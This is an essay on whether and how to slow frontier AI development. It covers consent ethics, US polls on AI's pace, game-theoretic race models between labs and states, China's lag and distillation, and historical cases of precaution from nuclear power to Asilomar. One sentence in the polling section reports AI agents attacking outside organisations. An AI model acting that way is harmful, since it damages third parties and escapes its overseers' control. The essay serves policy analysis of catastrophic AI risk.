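Contractualism doesn't necessarily favor caution, because the sick have complaints as well as the people put at risk. Suppose that waiting ten years would cut the launch risk from 5 to 2 percent. If the world waits, a woman with a year to live loses almost all her chance of a cure. If it doesn't, a healthy child faces an extra 3 percent chance of death. If we judge their complaints before the launch, hers is much stronger than the child's, and since contractualists don't simply add complaints together, it isn't obvious that billions of such children outweigh her. If we judge them after a failed launch, each child has lost a whole life and has a complaint at least as strong as hers.

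### The people who never agreed to wait

Accelerationists can argue that a dying woman never agreed to a moratorium either, and that it could delay a treatment that would save her. If nobody may impose a deadly policy without consent, a moratorium is as wrong as a launch. The argument from consent then forbids every option, much as Cass Sunstein says the strong precautionary principle does.

A natural reply is that AI would kill its victims, whereas a moratorium would only let patients die of disease. Most people think that killing is worse than failing to save. A surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to give his organs to five others who will die without them. This distinction applies to a company that decides not to build a dangerous system, but it is less convincing for a government that forbids everyone else to build one. The government is more like someone who holds back a lifeguard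 while a stranger drowns, which is much closer to causing the death than staying at home would be.

In *Killing and Letting Die*, an essay from the 1980s, Philippa Foot imagines rescuers driving to save five people from the tide who find someone trapped on the narrow road ahead. Foot thinks it would be wrong to drive over him to reach the five. If she is right, a police officer who stops the car does nothing wrong, although the five will drown. It is therefore permissible to hold back a rescuer when the rescue would kill someone else.

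With AI, though, the rescuers would only risk killing somebody, and people accept that risk when they let ambulances speed through towns. The distinction between doing and allowing harm can only change how much weight each death gets, not determine how much risk is too much. About 62 million people die each year, and a 1 percent risk of killing all 8 billion people means 80 million expected deaths. If all deaths count equally, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk by about 0.8 percentage points, even if we generously assume that superintelligence would prevent every death from the day of its launch. If a death that people cause counts ten times as much as one they fail to prevent, 0.08 points is enough. Anyone who accepts the distinction should be willing to wait for much smaller gains in safety, but waiting would still be wrong if it didn't lower the risk at all.

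A dying woman could reasonably try an experimental drug, because she would be risking only her own life. With superintelligence, she can't accept the risk for herself while her neighbour declines it, and under a moratorium she can't opt out of waiting. Somebody has to decide for both of them, which is why advocates of speed and advocates of caution both care what the public wants.

### How fast people want AI to advance

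*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026. Pew asked them whether AI is advancing "too quickly", "too slowly" or "at about the right pace", and they could also answer "not sure" (Pew Research Center, 2026). YouGov (2026) reported a similar question for *The Economist* in late spring. In September the AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development in America, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the results.

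| Survey | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| *Economist*/YouGov, May and June 2026 | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | About 25% | 8% |

The share who say "too fast" barely changed between the first survey and the last, even though in that time AI agents attacked outside organisations and the heads of leading companies began asking for a slowdown. Most of the public therefore seems to have reached this view independently of these events.

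Democrats are more worried than Republicans about the pace of AI development. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. The gap was smaller in YouGov's spring survey, at 71 and 66 percent. Donald Trump's opposition to a slowdown may have influenced some Republicans, but this is only a guess because the surveys differ in method. In Pew's survey, 68 percent of women and 58 percent of men chose "too quickly", as did majorities of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian adults.

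If people followed the self-interest that Bostrom describes, the old and the poor would favor speed most. He warns that their stated preferences may differ, and they mostly do. Pew Research Center found that the share who said "too quickly" ranged only from 61 to 65 percent across age groups. The other polls gave conflicting results about the young. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that people under 30 in the AP-NORC survey were more worried about the pace than people over 60, while YouGov found adults under 45 slightly more content with the pace than older adults.

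Younger people are more pessimistic about AI's effects. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC, *Washington Post* and Ipsos poll in which 65 percent of Americans under 30 called AI bad for society, against 53 percent of those aged 40 and over. Older people also care more about America leading the world in AI. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 56 percent of people aged 65 and over thought this extremely or very important, against 26 percent of those under 30. Differences by income go against Bostrom's prediction, at least in America. In a 2025 Quinnipiac poll, 60 percent of people in households earning over $200,000 expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, against 26 percent of those in households earning under $50,000.

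The pattern between countries is nearly the reverse. In a 2026 Ipsos survey that The Korea Times cites, only 38 percent of Americans thought the benefits of AI products outweighed the drawbacks, compared with 77 percent of respondents in Indonesia, 80 percent in India and 85 percent in China. Income doesn't fully explain the difference, since only half of Japanese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks. The National's *Mena leads world in AI jobs optimism as calls for regulation grow* (2026) describes a survey of more than 61,000 people in 32 countries, which found the developing world much more hopeful about jobs. But 85 percent of all respondents wanted global rules to ensure human oversight. These questions concern benefits, jobs and rules rather than the pace of AI development.

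Answers also depend on the alternatives a survey offers. A poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of American adults favoured a pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. A year later CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on 2,051 adults, found that very few wanted AI stopped completely, and that most wanted America to develop it faster than China. The two results are compatible, because "until it is safe" sounds like a delay rather than the permanent stop that "completely" suggests, and respondents may not have considered that safety could take decades to prove.

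### What an answer to a poll can authorise

An AI company can hardly say that Americans want it to hurry when only 2 percent told Pew that AI was advancing too slowly. Campaigners for a permanent ban don't have a majority in these polls either. About half of American adults now use chatbots, yet most adults still think AI is moving too fast, so buying or using AI doesn't amount to accepting its risks.

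An opinion about speed is not consent to the risk. A patient who consents to surgery knows what the operation is for and roughly how likely she is to die, and she can refuse. Someone who tells a pollster that the pace is about right has not accepted a 10 percent chance of extinction. People who answer "too fast" may be thinking mainly about jobs. In the ABC poll, 65 percent saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, while 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction. A more useful question would specify a risk, a benefit and a delay, such as whether people would wait five more years for new medicines if that cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 percent to 5 percent.

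People also doubt the institutions that would decide for them. About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, yet in Pew's survey 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that only 27 percent trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

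Democracies usually settle disputes over shared risks by letting a majority authorise a law that also binds the people it outvotes. A majority's approval is weaker than consent from each person, but stronger than approval from a company's board. It still comes from only one country. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, and the other 96 percent would also be at risk from a system built in California. Neither elections nor surveys of adults include children, who have the most years to lose.

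## Whether anyone can slow down while others race

Even if every American wanted AI to slow down, companies in other countries might carry on. Accelerationists often argue that this makes caution by one party worse than useless, because it hands the lead to somebody less careful. In full, the argument goes:

1. Several companies and countries can build very advanced AI, and if one of them stops, the others will go on.
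2. Whoever builds it first will largely determine how safe it is and who controls it.
3. The most careful developers are the ones most likely to stop.
4. If they stop, a less careful developer will get there first, and the world will be in more danger than before.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known argument in 2024 that America has to win this race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him calling the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful". People who fear AI also use the argument as a reason to work at a laboratory they consider safer than the rest.

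Each step is plausible, but a careful company that stays in the race also affects how its rivals behave. Suppose a careless company with no competitors would run a 30 percent risk of catastrophe. If a careful company enters with an even chance of finishing first and a risk of only 20 percent, the overall risk falls to 25 percent. But if competition makes both companies hurry, raising the careful company's risk to 30 percent and the careless one's to 40, the overall risk is 35 percent and the careful company should have stayed out. The race argument therefore depends on how rivals respond to one another, which several groups of economists and philosophers have modeled.

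### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, or "enmity", measures how much the team hates to lose.

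Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth se. But the cut also makes disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which happens 1/n of the time when there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en),

and teams take full precautions if this comes to 1 or more. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, safety is one half, so the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams it does so 80 percent of the time. If the two teams minded losing only half as much, they would take full precautions and there would be no disaster.

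An enmity of 1 means a team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as the disaster. That is extreme for two companies in the same city, though perhaps less so for two hostile governments. The model therefore gives people who want a safe race a reason not to exaggerate how bad losing would be.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information can make the race more dangerous. With two teams and an enmity of one half, the risk of disaster is zero when neither team knows any capabilities, 56 percent when each knows only its own, and 42 percent when all capabilities are public. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut corners on safety, and so does a leader who knows that a rival is close behind. But each team in the model chooses its safety level only once, so it can't use what it learns about a rival to answer caution with caution.

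### A catastrophe that deters nobody

Many people expect that a bad enough disaster would frighten everyone into stopping. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. He imagines two players who can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. Let V be the value of the prize, π the chance that the AI is safe, D the damage that a catastrophe does to each player, and I the cost of deploying. If the winner takes the whole prize, whoever deploys first can expect

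πV − (1 − π)D − I,

while the other player can expect

−(1 − π)D.

Both players suffer the same expected damage, so it cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever πV is greater than I, no matter how large D is.

For example, suppose the prize is worth 100, the damage is 1,000, the cost is 10, and the AI is 80 percent likely to be safe. The player who goes first expects −130 and the other expects −200. Each would rather go first, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range of such cases the "suicide region", which here covers prizes worth between 12.5 and 262.5. If the damage doubles, the payoffs fall to −330 and −400, but going first is still better by 70. The suicide region then extends to prizes of 512.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the range of prizes for which both players race at an expected loss.

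This result comes from assuming that if one player holds back, the other deploys anyway, just as soon and just as dangerously. Holding back then never prevents a disaster. Tan defends the assumption by saying that he is modelling a race already under way, in which each side expects the other to accelerate. He contrasts his work with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins. In their model, cooperation can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of being first.

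A small change to Tan's example shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose that when one player holds back, the other may do so too, in which case both get zero. Holding back is then the better choice if the chance of this is above 35 percent, or above 17.5 percent if the damage doubles. A larger catastrophe is a stronger deterrent after all, provided that one player's restraint may lead the other to hold back.

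Tan also includes the race argument in his model. If a player believes that its own AI would be 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 percent, going first reduces the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, which is worth another 100 to that player. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and finds the same reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman. The premium grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people who fear AI most have the most reason to hurry. Two rivals can both speed up because each believes it is the safer one, though at most one of them can be right.

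Tan suggests sharing the prize. In the example, promising the loser about 49 percent would remove the incentive to deploy before it was good for the two players together. He also suggests that a developer post a deposit and forfeit it for deploying without a safety certificate. To remove the suicide region completely, the deposit would have to be twice the damage of a global catastrophe, which he admits nobody could pay, though a smaller one would still help. In his account, monitoring can let a player wait if it sees that its rival is years from deploying, but a player that sees its rival is nearly ready may rush out an unsafe system.

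### When a firm can afford to stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, published in July 2026, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that keep improving a technology until each decides to stop for good. Each firm can react when the other stops. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. The danger comes from pushing the technology further, so it disappears once both have stopped.

A firm keeps advancing as long as the proportional gain in profit from doing so exceeds the hazard rate. Suppose progress raises a firm's profits by 3 percent a year through better products and by another 5 percent through taking customers from an equally good rival. The firm will continue until the hazard reaches 8 percent a year. If there were no customers to take, it would stop at 3 percent. So competition makes firms accept more danger, but only up to a limit.

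If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where a firm left alone would not want to go further. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops there, the other will notice and stop too.

An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong when firms can't see each other so clearly. The hazard is 30 percent a year while either firm is advancing. A firm's own progress raises its profits by 25 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 15 percent, and both discount future profits at 20 percent. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give the following values for a firm, measured in years of its present profits.

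| | Rival stops | Rival races forever |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm stops** | 5 | 1.5 |
| **Firm races forever** | 4 | 2.5 |

Each firm does best by copying the other, so two firms that trust each other will both stop, and they will be worth twice as much as if both had raced. But a firm that stops alone does worst of all, so two firms that would both like to stop may go on racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, so the firms would race even if each believed the other's promise to stop.

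Some leaders of AI companies describe their situation in much this way. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh quote both men as evidence that the companies have a coordination problem. This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because people in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer that everybody slow down. Stronger evidence would be a company keeping its promise to slow down once the others had done so, and neither man has yet faced that choice.

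### News and trust

Suppose one firm stops, but its rival keeps going until it learns that the first has stopped. In the example, if the rival takes more than four years on average to find out, stopping first is worth less than racing. Both firms may then race forever, in which case a disaster is certain eventually. If the rival finds out in six months, stopping first is worth about 4.2 years of profit, against 2.5 for racing. Placing outside evaluators inside each company, the first step in Amodei's plan, could help rivals find out sooner.

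A firm may also fear that its rival will never stop, whatever it hears. If the news takes two years, a firm in the example should stop first only if it is at least 64 percent confident that its rival would follow. If both firms are less confident than that, the only equilibrium is a race to disaster. At 90 percent confidence, the chance that two firms willing to stop would race forever is at most about 4 percent. If the news takes six months, the required confidence falls to 37 percent.

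Faster news doesn't always help, however. Suppose two firms are each 70 percent confident in the other. If news takes 40 months, they could both stop on an agreed date. If it takes 30 months, each is tempted to keep going until it has confirmation that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If it takes 24 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make an agreement harder to keep, even if a large improvement would make it easier.

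In the model, both firms know how large the hazard is. Real companies disagree about it. A company that thinks the hazard is lower than its gain from advancing will keep racing even if everyone else stops, so to the others it looks like the rival who never stops. Persuading such a company that the danger is real could help an agreement as much as monitoring the company more closely.

The danger may also remain after firms stop, if people keep using dangerous models. Fudenberg and Koh find that in that case a severe but steady risk would no longer hold firms back, because stopping wouldn't remove it. Only the prospect of a growing risk would hold them back. Firms that already face a high risk have less future profit to protect, so they may race for longer.

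*Racing to Ruin* assumes that a firm can't resume work after a pause, though in practice firms usually can. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops that assumption and models safety knowledge as improving at a fixed speed. Firms race when the hazard is low. When it is high, the leading firm pauses to let safety catch up, and two firms that are level can pace themselves together. When the hazard is moderate, either outcome is possible, depending on the firms' expectations. Faster safety progress favours pacing, while secrecy works against it because a firm that can hide its newest model can build a lead before anyone responds. These results don't require firms to care about the public, but pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted other people's losses as well as their own profits.

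### More competitors

Restraint usually gets harder with more than two firms. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model an industry that divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends a larger fraction on speed. Above a critical number of firms, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. As in Tan's model, they race because the catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

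In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they can afford to spend more on safety. According to a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. That would alarm accelerationists who fear concentrated power more than they fear AI, a concern the model does not account for.

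Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. The race argument implies the opposite. The likely reason is that a company needs less speed to beat a slower opponent.

Gan, whose earlier paper compared methods of pacing, is less hopeful about what one company can achieve. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) puts three racing laboratories into the scenario from that earlier paper, which lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If all three followed a rule that served their joint interest, the scenario would last 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4 percent. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partway and most of the benefit is lost. These figures describe a scenario and are not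 estimates for real laboratories.

In Gan's main case, laboratories hurry mostly because they are competing for commercial leadership. Forcing each one to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, without limiting its speed, would therefore reduce the risk only to about 54 percent. In September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan expects it to slow them little, because each company can still gain as much as before by speeding up.

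Complete openness would slow the race in his model. If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and each would face all the danger its own research added. Real companies publish late and withhold a good deal, and foreign rivals read what they publish.

### How much China depends on American work

A US law can bind every company in the United States but not companies in China, which is why Trump regards any slowdown as a gift to Beijing. How much a slowdown would help China depends on how far behind Chinese laboratories are and on what they would do without American ones to follow.

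In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimated that Chinese models were 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind without American work to build on. The first figure relies mainly on the research group Epoch, which found an average lag of about seven months. The second relies on the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. IFP calculated that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It estimated that Chinese laboratories make up about half of that lead through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

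ChinaTalk compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. They copy methods that Americans have already shown to work, and buy training data months later at a fraction of the price. They also pick up research gossip and sometimes steal secrets. If American labs held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese labs would have six months' less material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

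Limiting the computing power of American laboratories would use up only part of their lead. If a sixteenfold advantage is worth 13 months, and each doubling adds the same amount, halving a laboratory's computing power would shorten its lead by only a little over three months. Gan's model gives a similar result, with a laboratory taking about 22 months instead of 18 if it halves the share of its computing power devoted to research. ChinaTalk concludes that America could slow down somewhat without an agreement with China and probably keep its lead.

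These estimates are rough. Epoch dates models by their public release, but ChinaTalk's author thinks American companies hold theirs back longer, which would make the true lead about two months greater. Chinese laboratories might make up for their lack of chips with cleverer methods, though the author doubts it because American laboratories can run more experiments and also learn from Chinese discoveries. Still, the lag may be shorter than average in some kinds of work. China seems closest in agentic coding, in which AI writes code with little supervision, and this is worrying because that skill could most help AI to improve itself.

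American companies are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic reports early evidence that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects distillers to find workarounds. Resellers already offer Chinese customers access to Claude through foreign accounts. If the measures work, the American lead should grow at first, but an American slowdown would do less to slow China, because Chinese laboratories would no longer be following so closely. Stopping distillation and slowing down are therefore partial substitutes, and America can't expect the full benefit of both.

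Cutting China off from American technology may also push it to rely on itself. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) found that American export controls made AI development in China more expensive and uncertain. But the controls may also have increased the value of models that Chinese companies can run and adapt themselves.

A complete American stop would be much riskier than a slower pace. By ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese laboratories might reach today's American frontier in roughly 7 to 14 months, depending on how much they could still learn from existing American models. After that, they could advance without following anyone. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead even if China didn't slow down. The many years of slowdown Lifland wants would last far longer than that lead.

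TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier* reports that after Amodei's September essay, the Chinese government accused supporters of a slowdown of fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". The Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and malicious competition would serve nobody's interests. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would put the whole world in grave danger, and he wanted to keep advanced chips from China while the two sides talked. Guo objected to this hostility, but he didn't say whether China would slow down if America did, which is the question the race argument depends on.

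### When the race argument holds

The argument is sound when a rival would carry on regardless, is close enough to catch up soon, and is less careful. The careful party must also be able to stay ahead without becoming careless. Most of these conditions would probably hold if an American company shut down tomorrow, since its nearest rivals are only a few months away and no agreement requires them to stop.

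The argument that slowing down lets rivals take the lead is a weak objection to a law that slows every American company equally. Only foreign rivals could then take the lead, and they are probably too far behind to do so during a delay of a few months. The argument also doesn't show that a company should race as fast as possible. A company that believes it is safer than its rivals has a reason to stay near the front, but if it cuts its safety work to get there, it gives up the advantage that justified taking part.

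For a delay of years, the argument remains strong unless China slows down too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that an agreement between equally capable countries can hold only if a cheater would need a long lead to win decisively. If a few weeks' secret progress were enough, the other side would have no time to respond. Cheaper monitoring and faster responses can make such an agreement last longer. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the two governments begin by telling each other where their large data centres are and how capable their unreleased models have become. This wouldn't stop either from racing, but each would have a better idea of whether the other had slowed down.

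## Whether danger can be found by trial and error

Even if two governments told each other everything about their AI models, they would still have to find out which models were dangerous. Accelerationists mostly trust trial and error to do this, while people who want a pause or a moratorium fear a mistake too large to fix. Engineers, biologists and regulators had much the same argument about reactors, chemicals and altered genes, so history offers some test of both views.

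### Learning from mistakes

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky compared two ways of dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting harms and preventing them. Resilience means trying things, learning from mistakes and recovering in better shape. Wildavsky thought resilience usually makes people safer. One of his examples was jogging, which raises the chance of a heart attack during the run but lowers it for the rest of the day. Someone who avoids the small danger therefore misses a larger gain in safety.

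Wildavsky objected most to "trial without error", a rule that nobody may try something until they can guarantee that it will do no harm. Often the only way to find out whether something is harmful is to try it. Adam Thierer's case for permissionless innovation rests on the same reasoning. Wildavsky also thought that wealth saves lives, because richer people can buy better food, housing and medical care. A safety rule that makes people poorer may therefore kill some of them. *Risks in the Modern World*, a summary of his argument from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, says he wanted every such rule to save more people than it kills.

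In Wildavsky's view, anticipation suits dangers that people can predict and know how to prevent. When they lack that knowledge, they should rely more on resilience and keep money, skills and spare capacity ready for surprises. By that test, AI looks like a case for resilience, because hardly anyone can predict what next year's models will do. But Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover.

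In *No Moral Nukes* (1980), the political philosopher Robert Goodin used a similar exception to argue against nuclear power. He held that trial and error is appropriate only if people have good reason to expect errors to be small, and can recognise and correct them quickly. He thought reactors met neither condition. The physics that allows small accidents also allows large ones, and radiation can cause cancers that appear decades later.

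In *Trial Without Error*, a letter dated four days after the accident at Three Mile Island began, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident refuted his view and said that mistakes and accidents show that risk is part of life. The accident does support him up to a point, since the American nuclear industry improved its training afterwards and set up an institute to share what operators had learned. But the building around the reactor contained most of the radiation, so this was the kind of small error that Goodin allowed for.

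### Collingridge's dilemma

People can survive a mistake and still find it very hard to correct. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and the problem is now called Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what it will do. By the time they find out, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

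Collingridge doubted forecasts as much as Wildavsky did. He concluded that people should choose technologies whose faults they can discover quickly and fix cheaply, even if this means paying to keep an alternative available. A hospital that adopts an AI system for reading scans can drop it within days if it has kept its radiologists, but if it has dismissed them, it may need years to hire replacements. Similarly, a company can switch off a model that it rents out access to, but nobody can recall the copies once the company has published the model's weights.

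### Japan's nuclear shutdown

The best-measured example of harm from caution comes from Japan. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, the country's other reactors stopped, and by May 2012 none was running. Power companies burned more imported fuel instead and raised their prices by as much as 38 percent in some regions.

In *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) estimated how many people died because electricity prices rose. Prices rose by different amounts across regions because some had relied on nuclear power much more than others. The economists used these differences to estimate how much people cut their electricity use and how many more died in very cold weather. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with about 28 percent of Japan's population.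 By the count they used, the evacuation around the plant had killed 1,232 people, and radiation had killed few or none. They concluded that the shutdown had probably done more harm than good.

The estimate is uncertain, partly because the government was also urging people to save electricity, which makes the effect of prices harder to isolate. The comparison with the accident is also not quite the right one, because the shutdown could only prevent later accidents. If the rest of Japan suffered at the same rate as the 21 cities, higher electricity prices killed about 4,600 people. To save that many lives, the shutdown would have had to prevent nearly four accidents as deadly as Fukushima in under four years. The world had seen two accidents of that severity in about sixty years of nuclear power, so on these figures the shutdown was a mistake.

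A much worse accident could change the answer. In 2011 the prime minister, Naoto Kan, received a worst-case scenario in which Tokyo might have to be evacuated. Suppose such a disaster would kill 500,000 people. Lowering its chance by one percentage point would then save about 5,000 lives on average, slightly more than were lost because of the shutdown. Even a careful study of the deaths a precaution causes does not settle how many it prevents by making such a disaster less likely, which is the point in dispute with AI.

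### Warnings that nobody acted on

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) collects cases of the opposite mistake. When leaded petrol went on sale in America, many experts warned at a one-day hearing in 1925 that it would damage people's health. Oil companies chose lead over an alcohol additive that worked equally well, and for decades almost all the research came from the industry. At the peak in the mid-1970s, leaded petrol released about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year in both America and Europe. Once countries phased it out, the amount of lead in children's blood fell quickly.

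In the Japanese city of Minamata, the chemical company Chisso poisoned the bay with methylmercury, and people who ate the fish suffered severe damage to the brain and nerves. Doctors officially identified the disease in 1956. Chisso hindered research into the cause, the government put industrial growth first, and the pollution stopped only in 1968. Doctors at first missed the harm to unborn children because they believed the poison could not cross the placenta. By 2011 there were 2,273 officially recognised patients.

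Wildavsky could say that people eventually corrected both errors, but children breathed lead for about fifty years first. Collingridge's dilemma does not fully explain the delay, because experts warned about lead while it was still easy to choose something else. Trial and error also needs somebody independent to look for the error, and somebody willing to act on it against the people who profit.

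### Counting false alarms

If regulators acted on every early warning, they would also restrict many harmless things. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the agency's report, Hansen and Tickner tried to count how often this had happened. They searched the literature, interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and found 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a regulator had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67 percent confidence that the risk did not exist.

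Hansen and Tickner found that American officials had acted on a false alarm in four of the 88 cases. Officials had labelled the sweetener saccharin as a possible cause of cancer, hesitated to allow the irradiation of food, planted extra maize for fear of a blight that never returned, and vaccinated people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. In about a third of the cases, Hansen and Tickner judged the risk to be real. In another third, the evidence was still unsettled, as with long-term mobile phone use. The rest included scares that led to no regulation, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism.

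They conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but the count can't support so broad a claim. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, replied to an earlier version, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). He objected that its criteria could lead to a risk being labelled "real" when nobody had shown any harm, for example if a regulator's deliberately high estimate was treated as the true one. The number of false alarms would also rise from 4 to about 19 if half of the unsettled cases turned out to be harmless.

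The definition also leaves out some harmful precautions. Japan's shutdown would probably not count, because reactor accidents are a real danger, even if the shutdown killed more people than it saved. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019 would not count either, since no regulator was involved. The count also covers regulators who, by the agency's own account, often waited far too long. People who act only on strong evidence will raise few false alarms, but a rule that stopped AI development on much weaker evidence could raise many more.

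The swine flu case shows how reasonable people can make this mistake. In January 1976 a new strain of flu infected twelve soldiers at an American army base and killed one. It resembled the virus of 1918, and experts believed that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford set aside $135 million for vaccines, and 40 million Americans received one before the programme ended. The vaccination caused some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Waiting for evidence works only if the response is fast enough to catch up with the danger, and others thought distribution would take too long. They had a good reason, because in the epidemic of 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the massive outbreaks began.

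### What the cases leave out

The agency's editors chose their cases with the help of advisers, and most involve warnings that people ignored. A critic of regulation would choose Japan. The editors and the critic can both describe every case accurately and still mislead readers about how often each kind of mistake happens.

Suppose scientists raise 1,000 warnings, of which 100 are true, and regulators act on 80 of the true warnings and 180 of the false ones. A historian who studies only disasters will find 20 ignored warnings, while one who studies only needless rules will find 180 of those. Judging how well the regulators did requires both counts and an estimate of the harm each mistake caused.

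A fairer method is to begin with the warnings, before anyone knows which are true. The sociologist Allan Mazur did this in *True Warnings and False Alarms*, using 30 to 50 years of hindsight to judge 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, including those about DDT, fluoridation and contraceptive pills. He also notes that a false alarm damages regulators' credibility, which makes it harder for them to deal with the next danger.

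Even Mazur's method misses dangers that nobody warned about and inventions that people abandoned before they could help or harm anyone. And since nobody would be left to record human extinction, history is a much better guide to ordinary mistakes than to extinction, the mistake people most fear from AI.

### A pause that ended

Supporters of a pause often cite Asilomar. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some worried that altered laboratory bacteria might become new pathogens (Michigan Public, 2025). In July 1974 the Stanford scientist Paul Berg and ten other leading researchers published a letter asking colleagues to stop the riskiest experiments until they could meet. According to the Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*, more than a hundred scientists, lawyers and journalists met in California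 from 24 to 27 February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume, after a pause of about seven months, with precautions that matched its risk.

Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* credits the meeting with shaping laboratory biosafety levels and with the development of weakened organisms that could not live outside the laboratory. Researchers could also test the danger they feared on a small scale. In the late 1970s American scientists put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria inside a high-security laboratory, and found that the bacteria hardly ever infected mice. Evidence of this kind helped regulators relax the rules.

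No known epidemic has come from this work. That could mean that the precautions were effective or that there was little danger to begin with, and we can't tell which from the history. But Asilomar shows that a pause need not become permanent, at least when researchers can say what they fear and find a safe way to test it.

A pause in AI development would involve far more money. Commercial interest already existed in 1974, when Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer applied for a patent on the new technique, and *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes the tension between safety concerns and commercial hopes. But Genentech, which Boyer co-founded to exploit the technique, began only in 1976, after the pause. Anthropic and its rivals already have many billions of dollars of investors' money at stake.

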